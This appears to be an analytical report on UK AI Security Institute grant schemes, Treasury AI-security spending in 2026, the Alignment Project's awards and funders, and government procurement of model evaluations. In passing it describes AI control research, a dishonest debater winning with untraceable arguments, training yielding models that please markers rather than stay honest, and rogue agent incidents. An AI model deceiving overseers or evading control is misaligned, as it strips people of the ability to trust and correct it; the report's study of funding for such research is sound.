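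The post covered societal resilience in much less detail. It mentioned that AI could destabilise society in other ways, but it focused on technical solutions to misuse and loss of control, and AISI was hiring only for its safeguards, control and alignment teams. Resilience had been the whole purpose of the first grant scheme but was the least explained priority in the second.

Applicants could also propose work outside the four priorities. In its notice on the government's grants portal, the AI Security Institute welcomed other "innovative and impactful topics on safe and secure development of AI systems". The word "development" is a little odd here, because the fund was also meant to protect power stations and hospitals, and resilience is mostly about what happens after a system leaves its developer.

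### What an applicant would have read

Ministers described the fund differently. The UK government announced grants "to harden critical industries, prevent AI misuse, and ensure oversight and control". Feryal Clark, then minister for AI, talked about protecting infrastructure and removing barriers to adoption. Officials said that there were four challenges but did not list them. They described the danger of failures or misuse in finance, health care and energy, and then the need for people to be able to monitor autonomous systems and intervene, but only Hogarth mentioned alignment.

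A university group that works on software-writing agents like the electricity company's might have responded to the announcement by proposing to study how a faulty or hijacked agent could cause a blackout, and which manual checks would contain the damage. It would probably also have promised a working tool, because officials said the money was for applicants with "clear, tangible security solutions".

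The list of priorities would give the same group more choice. The group could plant faults in an agent's code and measure how many a second model catches, which is control research. It could also study how to reward an agent for honest work when the work is too complicated for a person to check. That is alignment research, and it may produce a proof or a negative result instead of a tool. AISI's rules allowed all these projects, but every proposal had to show a clear path to impact, which would have been harder for a theorist than for an engineer.

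The announcement was more useful to control researchers than to alignment researchers. Control researchers would recognise their work in the passage about monitoring and intervention, even without the technical term. A mathematician working on alignment could easily have stopped reading at the mention of financial markets.

Like ministers, the AI Security Institute emphasised misuse and security. Its grants page gave "cyber-attacks and AI misuse" as examples of the fields it would fund, and it described the four challenges in terms of disruption to critical sectors and attackers who get past safeguards. *Challenge Fund*, a listing on an effective altruism website, summarised this as protecting "financial markets, healthcare, and energy grids" from AI failures or misuse. The summary did not mention alignment, although members of the effective altruism movement have long supported alignment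 research and many alignment researchers use the site to look for work and money.

This does not show how many alignment researchers failed to apply. AISI held a webinar in the first week, and anyone who opened the guide would have seen the full list. But the number of applications was modest. The Systemic scheme had attracted over 300 in six weeks from teams with a British lead. The AI Security Institute's *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund* reports that the Challenge Fund, which was open to applicants worldwide, had received "over a hundred" after three months. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because the Challenge Fund had no fixed six-week window and so put less pressure on applicants to apply early.

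Payment terms were probably a bigger obstacle than wording. AISI originally planned to pay at the end of each project, after approving a final evaluation report, with earlier payments only by special arrangement. A small non-profit with a £200,000 project would have had to fund about a year of salaries from elsewhere. After complaints about cash flow, AISI switched to monthly payments in arrears. It also published guidance on costs and rewrote the list of priority areas to match its new research agenda more closely. The fund had been open for three months by then, and the effective altruism listing gave a deadline of 1 August 2025, so applicants had about two months to apply under the better terms.

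AISI's staff also had more influence over these projects than over the Systemic ones. Applicants first submitted a short expression of interest. An AISI "Research Sponsor" then helped shortlisted applicants revise their full proposals over four to six weeks. This help could have sharpened a theorist's vague idea or moved it closer to what AISI's own teams wanted.

### The missing list of awards

Officials promised in March 2025 to announce the successful projects within 12 weeks. AISI's timetable made this unlikely, because it allowed 12 weeks for the shortlist alone, up to about six for the full proposal and another 12 for the decision. A team could have waited until the start of October if it applied on the first day, or until the end of February 2026 if it applied at the August deadline.

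No public list of the Challenge Fund's winners has been found. For the Systemic grants, the AI Security Institute published the names of all 20 projects. A later version of its grants page, reproduced by the grant-search website Granted AI, links to example projects for the Systemic scheme but only to the details of the call for the Challenge Fund, which it lists as closed to applications. Some awards may appear in government spending records or in the acknowledgements of scientific papers, but these might not make a complete list.

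Without the list, nobody outside government can say how many grants AISI made, whether it spent the full £5 million, or how it divided the money. Alignment and control could have received all of it or none. Assuming that each of the four priorities received a quarter would be a guess, since AISI never promised equal shares and welcomed proposals in other areas. It is also impossible to check whether the ministers' emphasis affected the results. If nearly all the winners were working on cyber-attacks, that would suggest that applicants or assessors had followed the announcement, while a long list of alignment projects would suggest that it had mattered little.

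Even with a full list, classification would be a problem. The drift claim groups misuse with societal resilience, separately from alignment, control and evaluation. Much safeguards research doesn't fit this division. For example, a team might look for a way to train an open-weight model so that nobody can remove its refusals. The purpose is to prevent misuse, but the work consists of changing a model, much as alignment research does. Although people often worry both that public money is moving away from technical work on models and that it is moving away from the danger of uncontrolled AI, this project should count as good news only for the first worry.

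### The October 2026 plan

The next large sums for AI security were mostly not grants. On 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, HM Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, published a package of AI spending, detailed in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). In *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026), EconoTimes added up the itemised sums and got £621 million, of which £415 million was for four security programmes. The government did not publish the £621 million total.

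The table divides the biosecurity programme into its two parts. The last column is a judgement based on the Treasury's short descriptions.

| Allocation | Sum | Stated purpose | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | Using AI to detect and track biological threats | Applied research and surveillance |
| Other biosecurity work | £65 million | Better biological surveillance; medical countermeasures for priority pathogens | Surveillance and medical research |
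| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Testing AI systems, research, technical standards | Evaluation and other research |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | Using AI tools to find weaknesses in infrastructure and the economy | Operational defence |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Using AI agents to improve cyber-defences; includes a £25 million challenge fund | Operational defence, with some product development |

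About 29% of the £415 million is for AISI, the only one of the four programmes whose main subject is the behaviour of AI models. The other £295 million is for defending the country against disease and cyber-attack, and most of that work uses AI as a tool.

The biosecurity laboratory shows how broad the term "AI security" has become. Its scientists will use AI to detect and track biological threats. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that the laboratory would help Britain lead the world in "AI safety and security". Early detection is useful whether a pathogen came from a terrorist using a chatbot, a laboratory accident or an animal. Better detection and countermeasures would reduce the harm from AI-assisted attacks, so the laboratory counts as societal resilience. But nothing in the Treasury's description suggests that it will study whether models help people make weapons, or how to prevent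 models from doing so.

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that make the most capable models, are also supporting the laboratory. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI will contribute £100 million in computing and model credits, with access to relevant models, and Anthropic will give up to £100 million in credits, access and technical help. Together, these contributions could be worth twice the laboratory's public funding, by the government's valuation. They are services and not cash, so a count of research funding shouldn't include them.

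The two cyber programmes are mainly operational. According to Professional Security, the vulnerability centre will sit within the NCSC and look for weaknesses before attackers find them. ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) describes the Cyber Shield as a nationwide defensive network built from AI agents. The Shield's £25 million challenge fund, separate from AISI's, is for British AI and cybersecurity innovators.

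A national network of AI agents will need some of the research that AISI described under "control". An agent that can repair a power company's software can also break it, and an attacker who hijacked the agent would inherit its permissions. James Mackay, chief executive of the training company MetaCompliance, told Professional Security that nobody yet knew how far these tools would act without human oversight. The Treasury planned a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting where companies can try out new products, to help firms deploy such agents, but it set aside no money for research on controlling them.

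Four days later the Budget added funding for something closer to that problem. Professional Security reported £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to "rogue agentic incidents". This covers harm from AI systems acting on their own, which was missing from the government's examples when it renamed AISI. The unit will act after something has gone wrong, so it resembles an accident investigation branch more than a research programme. Its findings could be very useful to control researchers, who otherwise have to invent most of their test cases. The same report lists £154 million for strengthening cyber-defences, which may include the £130 million already promised for the two cyber programmes, so adding the figures could count the same money twice.

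Some safety-related money is not listed under security. The Treasury gave £60 million to a procurement scheme for research and development, and techUK put the figure at £80 million after the Budget. The scheme will pay companies for solutions in health and care, and in AI security, assurance and safe adoption. Assurance means checking, usually by an independent party, that a system does what its supplier claims. The Treasury also announced £10 million a year for work on how AI will change jobs, and £23 million over three years for an institute that studies AI's economic effects. Research on how workers and industries will cope with AI could have gone under societal resilience, but the Treasury put the economics institute under growth. Counting these items as safety would raise the total for resilience without changing the work.

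None of the allocations is specifically for alignment. The nearest is the £120 million for AISI, which the Treasury tied to testing, research and technical standards. AISI has its own alignment and control teams and can presumably use part of the money for them or for outside grants. Even a tenth would be £12 million, not far below the £15 million that AISI announced for the Alignment Project at its launch. Ministers published separate sums for disease surveillance and for finding software flaws, but left AISI to decide how much to spend on alignment. The Treasury also gave no period over which AISI would spend the £120 million.

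## Alignment and control: the Alignment Project

The Alignment Project, AISI's third grant scheme, deals only with the danger that an AI system will act against people's wishes. Its grants could usually reach £1 million, five times the ceiling of the two earlier schemes. AISI let researchers use almost any method to address this danger. Some of the projects it chose look like ordinary economics or applied mathematics, and whether they count as safety research depends on how much weight one gives to the researchers' purpose.

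### Two questions

Applicants had to address at least one of two questions from the AI Security Institute. The control question was how to prevent AI systems from taking actions that endanger collective security, even when the systems may attempt them. The alignment question was how to design systems that don't attempt such actions.

In the hospital example, a control team would stop the agent from deleting referrals, and an alignment team would train it not to try. Either team could succeed without making progress on the other's problem.

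The AI Security Institute (AISI) limited the fund to "mitigations" for risks from "misaligned" AI systems. "Misaligned" leaves out most research on misuse, since a chatbot that helps a criminal is usually doing what its user wants. However, a company that had trained the chatbot to refuse could also call its help a failure of alignment. "Mitigations" may not have ruled out evaluation, such as counting how often agents misbehave, even though counting doesn't stop the misbehaviour. When someone asked at a webinar whether the fund was only for defences, AISI replied that it would also consider projects on new threats if they were relevant to AI safety and potentially useful.

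When an applicant asked about international relations, governance and policy studies, AISI said it welcomed non-technical proposals that fitted the fund's priorities. It would also accept research on software security, hardware security and data privacy if applicants linked it to AI safety and security risks. Research on image models was eligible, as was research on text models. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, people who were unsure whether their idea counted as "AI alignment and control" should apply anyway and let AISI decide.

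The Systemic grants covered almost any danger from AI, but researchers could not use them to try to fix the model. The Alignment Project funded work on the model, its surroundings or the theory behind it, as long as the danger came from the AI system's own behaviour. A privacy researcher could have applied for a Systemic grant to study how hospitals can protect patient records from AI tools they don't fully understand. She could also have applied to the Alignment Project to look for a way to stop an agent from passing on records that its users had told it to keep private.

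### An agenda for newcomers

AISI arranged its research priorities by academic discipline, roughly from most theoretical to most experimental, and advised readers to go straight to their own field. OpenAI, one of the fund's backers, said in its announcement *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that the topics included computational complexity theory, economic theory, game theory, cognitive science, information theory and cryptography.

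UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* is arranged by discipline, so a cryptographer can find the cryptography questions without first learning the vocabulary of AI safety. AISI wanted applications from researchers "who may have never considered this topic before", whereas a list arranged by type of danger, such as deception or sabotage, would have suited people who already worked on alignment. AISI said it had deliberately concentrated on areas that it thought the AI safety community underrated, so the agenda is a poor guide to what AISI considered most important in alignment as a whole. AISI also warned applicants not to treat the length of an entry as a sign of its importance, because its staff and their collaborators had worked on some areas more than others.

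*Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the project's agenda "surprisingly theoretical / broad".

An old problem in alignment helps to explain why AISI wanted theorists. If an AI system becomes too capable for people to check its work directly, they might have two copies of it debate each other before a human judge and reward the winner, in the hope that honesty is the winning strategy. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist when the fund opened, described an early test of this in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and runs a podcast. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes had people play the debaters and argue about physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. She found and fixed several flaws in the rules but couldn't fix one, which let a dishonest debater win with an argument so long and complicated that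 neither side could find the mistake in it. The honest debater could say only that there was probably a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest one would reply that an opponent who knew of a mistake should be able to point to it.

Irving said there was still no good solution. The difficulty is partly about how much a judge or debater with limited computing power can verify. Complexity theorists have studied such questions for decades without thinking about AI safety.

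Irving described the Alignment Project as a bet that the world had never put the best researchers from other fields on alignment. If so, some useful results may be easy to find, and a strong mathematician might make progress within a year just by choosing better definitions. The bet would fail if alignment needed decades of deep theory. Irving accepted that this would be "very rough", because he thinks there is little time. A grant of two years or less would not help much in that case.

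AISI welcomed people who were new to alignment but wanted them to be established in another field. When a career changer asked whether people without much research experience could apply, AISI replied that it was less likely to approve applicants who had no evidence of successful work in their field. PhD students could join a team but could lead one only if their university employed them.

### Systems more powerful than today's

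The Alignment Project focuses on "transformative AI", by which UK AISI means future models more powerful than any that exist today. AISI considers current methods of training and controlling AI probably inadequate for such models. The 2024 Systemic call asked applicants to think two to five years ahead and put less emphasis on highly advanced capabilities. A proposal on how to supervise a system that outperforms every human expert would have been hard to fit into that call, but it is close to the Alignment Project's main focus.

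The two schemes differ more in the capabilities they consider than in the dates. AISI set no year for the arrival of transformative systems, and some of the people who ran the fund think they could arrive soon. In 2026 Irving and several colleagues founded a research organisation called Resolution and warned in their launch post that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might arrive "in the next few years". That is roughly within the five years the Systemic call covered, so someone who shares their view would see little reason for that call to set advanced capabilities aside.

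### The first round

UK AISI received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced the awards in February 2026 and said the projects came from eight countries.

Most applicants were rejected at the first stage, where AISI's own researchers judged short forms. Each form allowed 500 words for the problem statement, 500 for deliverables and 200 for the budget. UK AISI's *How to apply* scheduled one week, from 10 to 17 September 2025, for choosing which applications would go further. If every applicant used the full allowance, AISI's staff had nearly a million words to read. They may have taken longer than planned, but the timetable suggests that AISI did not expect so many applications.

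About one in eight applicants to the Alignment Project reached the shortlist, and about three in five of those won a grant, compared with one in four shortlisted teams in the Systemic scheme. The Alignment Project's applicants therefore depended more on the first, brief assessment, which probably helped people who could quickly explain why their research mattered for alignment. That would have been harder for an economist who had never written about AI than for someone already in the field, even though newcomers were invited to apply.

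As in the Challenge Fund, shortlisted applicants worked with a Research Sponsor from AISI to improve their proposals. In the Alignment Project this took about a month. A separate panel then assessed the proposals, so that sponsors would not judge work they had helped to write. Proposals had to meet five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability, and the team's ability to deliver. Actionability was an awkward requirement for theoretical work, which AISI also wanted to fund. It asked for tangible outputs and some thought about the needs of industry or regulators, which a theorem about idealised learning systems may not meet for years. AISI softened this requirement in its answers to applicants, saying that it had no preference between theoretical and experimental work, or between immediate and long-term benefits, and that it accepted research papers as a deliverable.

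Each funder in the coalition could score the full applications by its own criteria, so the 60 awards are evidence of what a group of governments, companies and charities would fund under AISI's definition, not only of what AISI wanted.

### Three awards, as a supporter and a sceptic would describe them

AISI described three of the projects in its announcement to show the range of the portfolio. They are useful tests of the definition because a sceptic could plausibly call each of them something else.

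LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, is building a system called Scientist AI. One part tracks where information on the web came from and how far to trust it. If a shop's website claims that a herbal tea cures diabetes, for example, the system should learn that the shop made the claim, not that the tea works. Another part uses one component to propose hypotheses and a second to check them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the argument. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency, or tendency to pursue its own goals, as possible. This addresses alignment because a system without goals has no reason to deceive anyone.

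A sceptic would call LawZero's project an attempt to make AI more accurate. AISI had told Systemic applicants that fine-tuning a model to be more factual was out of scope, and separating facts from opinions is a similar aim. Companies might also pay for the research anyway, because a model that judges evidence well is a better product. The objection is fair for the part that tracks sources but weaker for the checker, because LawZero is trying to reduce the checker's agency while most companies are trying to give their systems more. Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, which guides the fund's direction. A separate panel and selection board decided on applications, and AISI said it would take conflicts of interest into account.

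Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues work on mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies which rules would lead self-interested people to a good outcome. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, for example, bidders have no reason to lie about how much they value the object. The related field of information design studies who should know what, and when. The team will study how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time, and what happens when designers choose what the system remembers. Unlike an employee, an AI agent can be made to forget a conversation, so an inspector could perhaps question the same agent many times, erasing its memory each time, and check its answers for inconsistencies.

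The project is relevant to alignment because economists have long studied how to deal with someone who knows more than you do and may want something different. Its title mentions both alignment and control, and it fits both. But AISI also describes the work as designing institutions and "rules of the game" around AI systems and giving policymakers tools to govern them. A sceptic would call that economic theory or AI governance, and with a little rewriting it could have been a Systemic project. Its value for alignment also depends on whether AI systems respond to incentives as economists' models assume, which is part of what the team would need to find out.

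Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model during training to reduce its errors. Training can produce many different models, and nobody can predict which one will result. Two of them might score equally well in training even though one is honest and the other has learned to please the people marking its answers. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an optimiser, Energy Conserving Descent, whose results follow a known probability distribution. The hope is that researchers could use this to make training more likely to produce an honest model.

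This award is the hardest to defend. The team will test the optimiser at a meaningful scale and examine whether changing one part of the model speeds up training and improves performance. Any AI company would want these results. The alignment benefit depends on a later step, in which the researchers steer training towards complex, aligned solutions and away from simpler, misaligned ones. To do that, they need to know which solutions are aligned, which the optimiser can't be used to determine. If the project succeeds at everything except this last step, British taxpayers and their partners will have helped pay for a better way to train AI models.

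*MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, a notice from Stanford's department of management science and engineering, describes two more awards. Ben Van Roy will build a general mathematical model of how training can produce a misaligned system that poses a catastrophic risk. John Duchi will lead a project with Van Roy and Ramesh Johari on what data AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences. The table classifies all five awards by field and question.

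| Project | Led from | Field | Question | What a sceptic might call it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | LawZero | Machine learning | Alignment | Making AI more factual |
| Mechanism and information design for alignment and control | Yale; MIT | Economics | Both | Economic theory or AI governance |
| Precision optimisation and symmetry breaking | Stanford | Optimisation | Alignment | Better training methods |
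| A Mathematical Model of Misalignment | Stanford | Mathematics | Alignment | Theory with no immediate use |
| (Mis)aligned Preferences | Stanford | Statistics | Alignment | Better data on what customers want |

Van Roy's project is the clearest case of the five because it is entirely about misalignment and has no obvious commercial use. None of the five is purely about control, although AISI listed that question first. But AISI chose its three for variety, and Stanford publicised its own staff's awards, so these projects can't show how the other 55 divide. AISI's complete list of awards is a better source for that, but its titles need the same caution as those of the Systemic grants. From the title alone, one would probably class "Precision optimisation and symmetry breaking" as mathematics or physics.

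The awards share a purpose that the researchers declared. This is a weaker test than AISI used for the Systemic grants, where it asked what the researcher would change, because a purpose is easy to add to an application. But a stricter rule might have kept out the people AISI hoped to attract, since an economist's or physicist's first alignment project will usually look a lot like economics or physics.

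### Who paid

The fund had over £15 million at its launch and over £27 million by February 2026. OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the total. AISI and the department named the other funders but did not say how much each gave.

The public bodies backing the project at its launch were AISI, Canada's AI Safety Institute, UK Research and Innovation, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk research for the British government. The private backers included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (Amazon's cloud-computing business) and the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research also joined. In February 2026, Australia's AI Safety Institute, OpenAI, Microsoft and several smaller philanthropic and investment funds joined. The project's funding grew by £12 million, of which about £6.4 million came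 from sources other than OpenAI.

These figures give only an upper limit for the public share. Without OpenAI's contribution, about £21.4 million remains, or 79% of the fund. Amazon also offered up to £5 million in cloud-computing credits, according to the UK government, but it is unclear whether the £27 million includes them. If it does, the limit falls to about £16.4 million, or 61%. The true share is probably lower still, because Anthropic, Microsoft and the charities presumably gave something. Some of the public money comes from Canada and Australia.

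Some of the support may not have been grants. Companies could receive venture capital, which can help alignment research but doesn't belong in a count of grants, because the investor takes a share of the business and hopes to make a profit.

AISI recommended lengths of four to six months for projects it funded directly and six to 24 months for the fund in general. It didn't explain the difference, but a likely reason is that the government's financial year ends in March, about four months after AISI planned to tell applicants its decisions. If teams followed the guidance, AISI paid for the shorter projects and its partners paid for the longer ones. This is only weak evidence of where AISI's money went, because AISI allowed later starts and treated the limits as flexible.

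When AI companies pay for research on whether AI systems can be trusted, that research may not be independent. OpenAI said its grant would not influence the selection process and would only increase the number of already vetted projects the fund could support. It argued that companies are best placed to do research that needs their most advanced models and a lot of computing power, while independent researchers are often better at conceptual work. It also wanted outsiders to pursue ideas that would still be useful if the companies' current methods stopped working.

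This arrangement protects the fund fairly well from OpenAI's influence, because the company joined after the reviewers had finished. The founding members had more opportunity to influence the results, since the rules let each funder apply its own scoring. It is unclear whether Anthropic or any other company did so.

### "Available" or "awarded"

Official descriptions differ on whether the £27 million was the funding available or the amount awarded. In February 2026 the department said that the money was "now available" for alignment research, "backing some 60 projects". The AI Security Institute (AISI) also called it the total funding available. By August, AISI was saying on the project's home page that over £27 million "were awarded" to over 60 projects in the first round.

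The difference matters because the department was promising a second round at the time. If £27 million was the whole fund, some of it might have been for projects AISI had not yet chosen. If AISI awarded it all in the first round, the second round would have needed new money.

"Awarded" is probably right, because it comes from the later and more specific statement and fits OpenAI's explanation that its contribution would pay for more projects "in the current round". Sixty projects sharing £27 million would average £450,000 each, which is within the range of £50,000 to £1 million. But confirming this would require the individual grant amounts, and the figure may include computing credits as well as cash. Resolution's founders, some of whom had worked on the fund, called it "the £30m Alignment Project", which may be rounding.

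The amount awarded also differs from the amount spent. AISI pays in arrears, so a two-year project that began in early 2026 would have received only part of its grant by that autumn.

### The second round

In February 2026, both AISI and the department said that a second round would open in the summer, and AISI's page of research priorities still gave that date in March. By August, a new notice on the home page said, without giving a reason, that AISI was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026" but expected to run further academic grant programmes.

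AISI did not describe the round as cancelled, and the notice covers only 2026, so the fund could return later. The phrase "academic grant programs" could include other alignment schemes, though these might exclude the companies and independent teams that could apply to this one. The Treasury did not say whether any of AISI's £120 million from October 2026 was for a new round.

The change affected over 700 unsuccessful applicants, whom AISI had told they could revise their proposals for future rounds. Forty-one of them had reached the shortlist and spent weeks developing a full application with AISI's help. AISI already had a pool of partly assessed proposals that a second round could have used at little extra cost.

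### Irving and Resolution

Irving left AISI in 2026 to become chief scientist of Resolution, a non-profit that he and his colleagues first launched as Sequent. Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau of AISI's alignment team were also co-founders, and more of the team's researchers were to follow. The other founders came from Timaeus, a research group that uses a mathematical theory of learning to study how neural networks develop during training.

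Neither AISI's notice nor Resolution's launch post connects these departures with the second round, and the fact that they happened within months of each other is not evidence that one caused the other. The departures may matter more for the grants AISI had already made, because it had offered teams regular contact with its alignment researchers, some of whom were leaving.

Resolution's founders want better reasons to believe that an AI system will behave well in situations nobody has tested. They think companies mostly fix problems in their models as they find them, without learning when the same methods will fail. One of Resolution's aims is to prove asymptotic guarantees, which would show that a training method can make unsafe behaviour arbitrarily rare given enough training and data. The founders expect to prove this only for simplified versions of neural networks, under stated assumptions.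 They would then try to bring real training methods closer to those assumptions. They admit that all their lines of research could fail, and they plan to publish the obstacles they find as well as any successes.

The money came from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base grant of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on successful hiring and on how much computing power Resolution needs. Coefficient Giving will be the only funder at first. Confirming the grant took six weeks from the first conversation, while AISI had planned for about ten weeks between the deadline and its last decisions, for grants of up to £1 million.

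At the exchange rate behind OpenAI's figures, $160 million is about £119 million. That is more than four times the Alignment Project's whole fund and almost the same as AISI's £120 million from the Treasury. The base grant alone, about £81 million, is three times the Alignment Project's fund. Public funding had quickly become smaller by comparison. When the Alignment Project opened, Transformer calculated that Open Philanthropy had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year, well below the £15 million that AISI and its partners were offering. About a year later, the same funder promised over 13 times as much to a single organisation, though probably to be spent over several years.

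Resolution will also work differently from the Alignment Project. AISI funded 60 teams, many of them in universities, and wanted newcomers with unfamiliar ideas. Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, with many working together in Berkeley, California. Its founders argue that groups in separate organisations might exchange ideas only every six months, which would allow very few exchanges if superintelligence is a few years away. They also want AI systems to do much of the research, which requires expensive computing and tight security.

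The founders acknowledge that Resolution will make it harder for other organisations to hire experienced alignment researchers, who are scarce. It will offer salaries well above what universities and charities usually pay. It doesn't plan to train early-career researchers, so someone else would have to. The base grant includes money for alignment research outside Resolution, but the founders describe the sum only as "small".

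## Evaluation: research that governments mostly do themselves or buy

Testing models has been AISI's core work since it opened. It has run grant schemes for resilience, a mixture of security problems, and alignment, but never for evaluation. Michelle Donelan gave a reason when she announced the Systemic grants in May 2024, telling Computer Weekly and other outlets that "with evaluation systems for AI models now in place", the next phase was to make AI safe across society.

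Her reason doesn't fit what AISI did next. Five months later, her old department hired a contractor to run a fund for outside evaluations. Officials wrote in the Contracts Finder notice (2025) that AISI needed to "massively increase" its number of tests. So AISI was still paying outsiders for evaluation, but not through grants. A more practical explanation is that testers need access to unreleased models, some tests have to stay secret, and a government can specify a test in advance more easily than a discovery. Each of these reasons applies to some evaluation work but not all.

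### What AISI's own staff do

The AI Security Institute (AISI) put its funding at £66 million per financial year when Geoffrey Irving was still its chief scientist. That is more than twice the total that AISI and its partners announced at launch for all three grant schemes, even though the schemes run for longer than a year. Only part of the £66 million pays for evaluation, because it also funds policy and operations staff and AISI's own alignment and control teams. The public figure is not broken down by type of research.

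AISI's technical staff grew quickly, from two dozen researchers in February 2024 (AISI, *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, 2024) to more than 30 that May (AISI, *Fourth progress report*) and over 100 now. AI companies let AISI's staff test models before release, which few university teams could arrange.

AISI's staff run the tests because they have access to unreleased models, but writing a test doesn't require that access. A test is a set of tasks with a marking scheme, so an outsider can build one using public models and give it to AISI to run on the unreleased ones. AISI has bought many of its tests this way.

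A simpler reason for the missing evaluation scheme may be that AISI organises its research by problem. Most of these problems start with a measurement, such as how much AI systems can help with attacks (cyber misuse) or how reliably they behave as intended (alignment). Evaluation is a method that almost every team uses, so a funder that names its schemes after problems wouldn't name one after evaluation. The other schemes could still fund it. AISI invited Challenge Fund applicants to help develop "tools, evaluations, and mitigations", and two of the 20 Systemic awards are for evaluating AI agents.

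### What AISI buys

The buying began under AISI's predecessor, a taskforce that paid Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity company, £406,100 for tests of cyber capabilities. The taskforce justified the choice by citing the firm's "unique capability" (Find a Tender). The table lists that contract and five that AISI's parent department signed later.

| Supplier | Value | What the government bought |
|---|---|---|
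| Trail of Bits | £406,100 | Tests of models' cyber capabilities |
| Gray Swan | £440,000 | Secret hacking exercises |
| Rethink Priorities | £545,000 | Tests of the separate skills needed for a cyber-attack |
| Hack The Box | £590,500 | Simulated infrastructure networks for AI agents to attack |
| Smarter Society | £2.3 million | Administration of a fund for outside evaluations |
| Rethink Priorities UK | £5 million | Research and tests on cyber and autonomous capabilities |

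The six contracts total about £9.3 million, more than the government promised for the whole Systemic scheme. The list is incomplete, since the department also sought a supplier for chemistry and biology tests (Stotles, *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations*). Other purchases may be hard to find if they were categorised like the £545,000 contract, which the department filed under "Surveillance system" on Contracts Finder (2025).

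The largest contract is worth £5 million, as much as the entire Challenge Fund. Eighteen organisations bid for it, and its final value was double the initial estimate, according to Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025). According to a notice copied in Intelapp's *AI Strategic Business Partner*, AISI also wanted its contracts to "stimulate the wider safety research marketplace", which sounds more like a reason to give grants.

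At least one contract explicitly required secrecy. The department's 2024 contract for an "Offensive Cyber Capability Measurement", listed on Contracts Finder (2024), was for "non-public" capture-the-flag scenarios, in which the player breaks into a practice computer and retrieves a hidden piece of text. If AISI published the scenarios, solutions would soon appear online and developers might train on them, even by accident, so a model could pass from memory. The Systemic grants suited this work badly because recipients had to share their results.

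The AI Security Institute (AISI) doesn't keep all its tests secret. In November 2024 it released dozens of evaluations for anyone to use. Secrecy is a good reason to buy a particular set of hacking exercises by contract. But most research on how to test models well could be public, so secrecy is a poor reason to have no grants for it.

### The bounty

On 5 November 2024, while the Systemic call was open, AISI launched a bounty for tests of dangerous autonomous behaviour, such as an AI system copying itself across the internet. It also offered to buy or license agent scaffolding, the tools and instructions that help a model carry out long tasks. Evaluators need good scaffolding because a capable model can look harmless with poor tools.

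Applicants first submitted a design, which a member of AISI's technical staff reviewed. Those whose idea for a test passed received £2,000 for computing costs. AISI expected to pay another £3,000 to £15,000 for a finished test, or £100 to £200 per hour of development, but only if the test met its criteria.

Interest was higher than expected, and AISI extended the first deadline by two weeks, to 14 December. Final submissions were due by 15 March 2025. AISI does not appear to have published the number of winners, the total it paid or a list of the tests it accepted. The money may have come from the fund that Smarter Society administered, because Smarter Society's contract began two weeks before the bounty opened and ended two weeks after final submissions were due. AISI did not name the fund in the bounty's terms.

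AISI also made the boundary of its first grant scheme, the Systemic grants, less clear. Its guidance for the grants had placed model evaluations under model safety, outside the scheme. But when it explained how the bounty differed from the grants, it described model evaluations as "just one component" of reducing the risks of AI across society.

### The European Commission's tender

The European Commission also chose contracts, but for its work as a regulator, a role AISI doesn't have. The Commission's AI Office enforces the European Union's AI Act, which lets it evaluate general-purpose models to check whether their makers comply. In 2025 the Commission put out a tender for help with this work, worth €9.08 million according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*.

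The tender had six lots, or separately awarded parts. The last column of the table is the author's own classification.

| Lot | Subject | Winner, where announced | Type of evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Consortium led by FAR.AI | Misuse |
| 2 | Cyber offence | | Misuse |
| 3 | Loss of control | | Alignment and control |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | FAR.AI is a subcontractor | Either |
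| 5 | Sociotechnical risks | Technopolis Group and partners | Effects on society |
| 6 | Software for testing AI agents | | Any |

FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, will work with the AI Office for three years, according to its *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). One of its partners, SecureBio (2026), had already won a contract for biological threat tests from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The consultancy Technopolis Group expects its work to last until the end of 2028. No winner for the loss-of-control lot is publicly known. If the money were split evenly among the lots, this one would get about €1.5 million, though the lots differ in scope.

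For the five lots on risks, the Commission wanted regular briefings, workshops to model each risk and set thresholds, and new tests "private to the Commission" (European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*). A regulator needs private tests more than a research institute does, because a company that knew the questions could train its model to pass them without making it any safer, and the AI Office might then clear a dangerous model.

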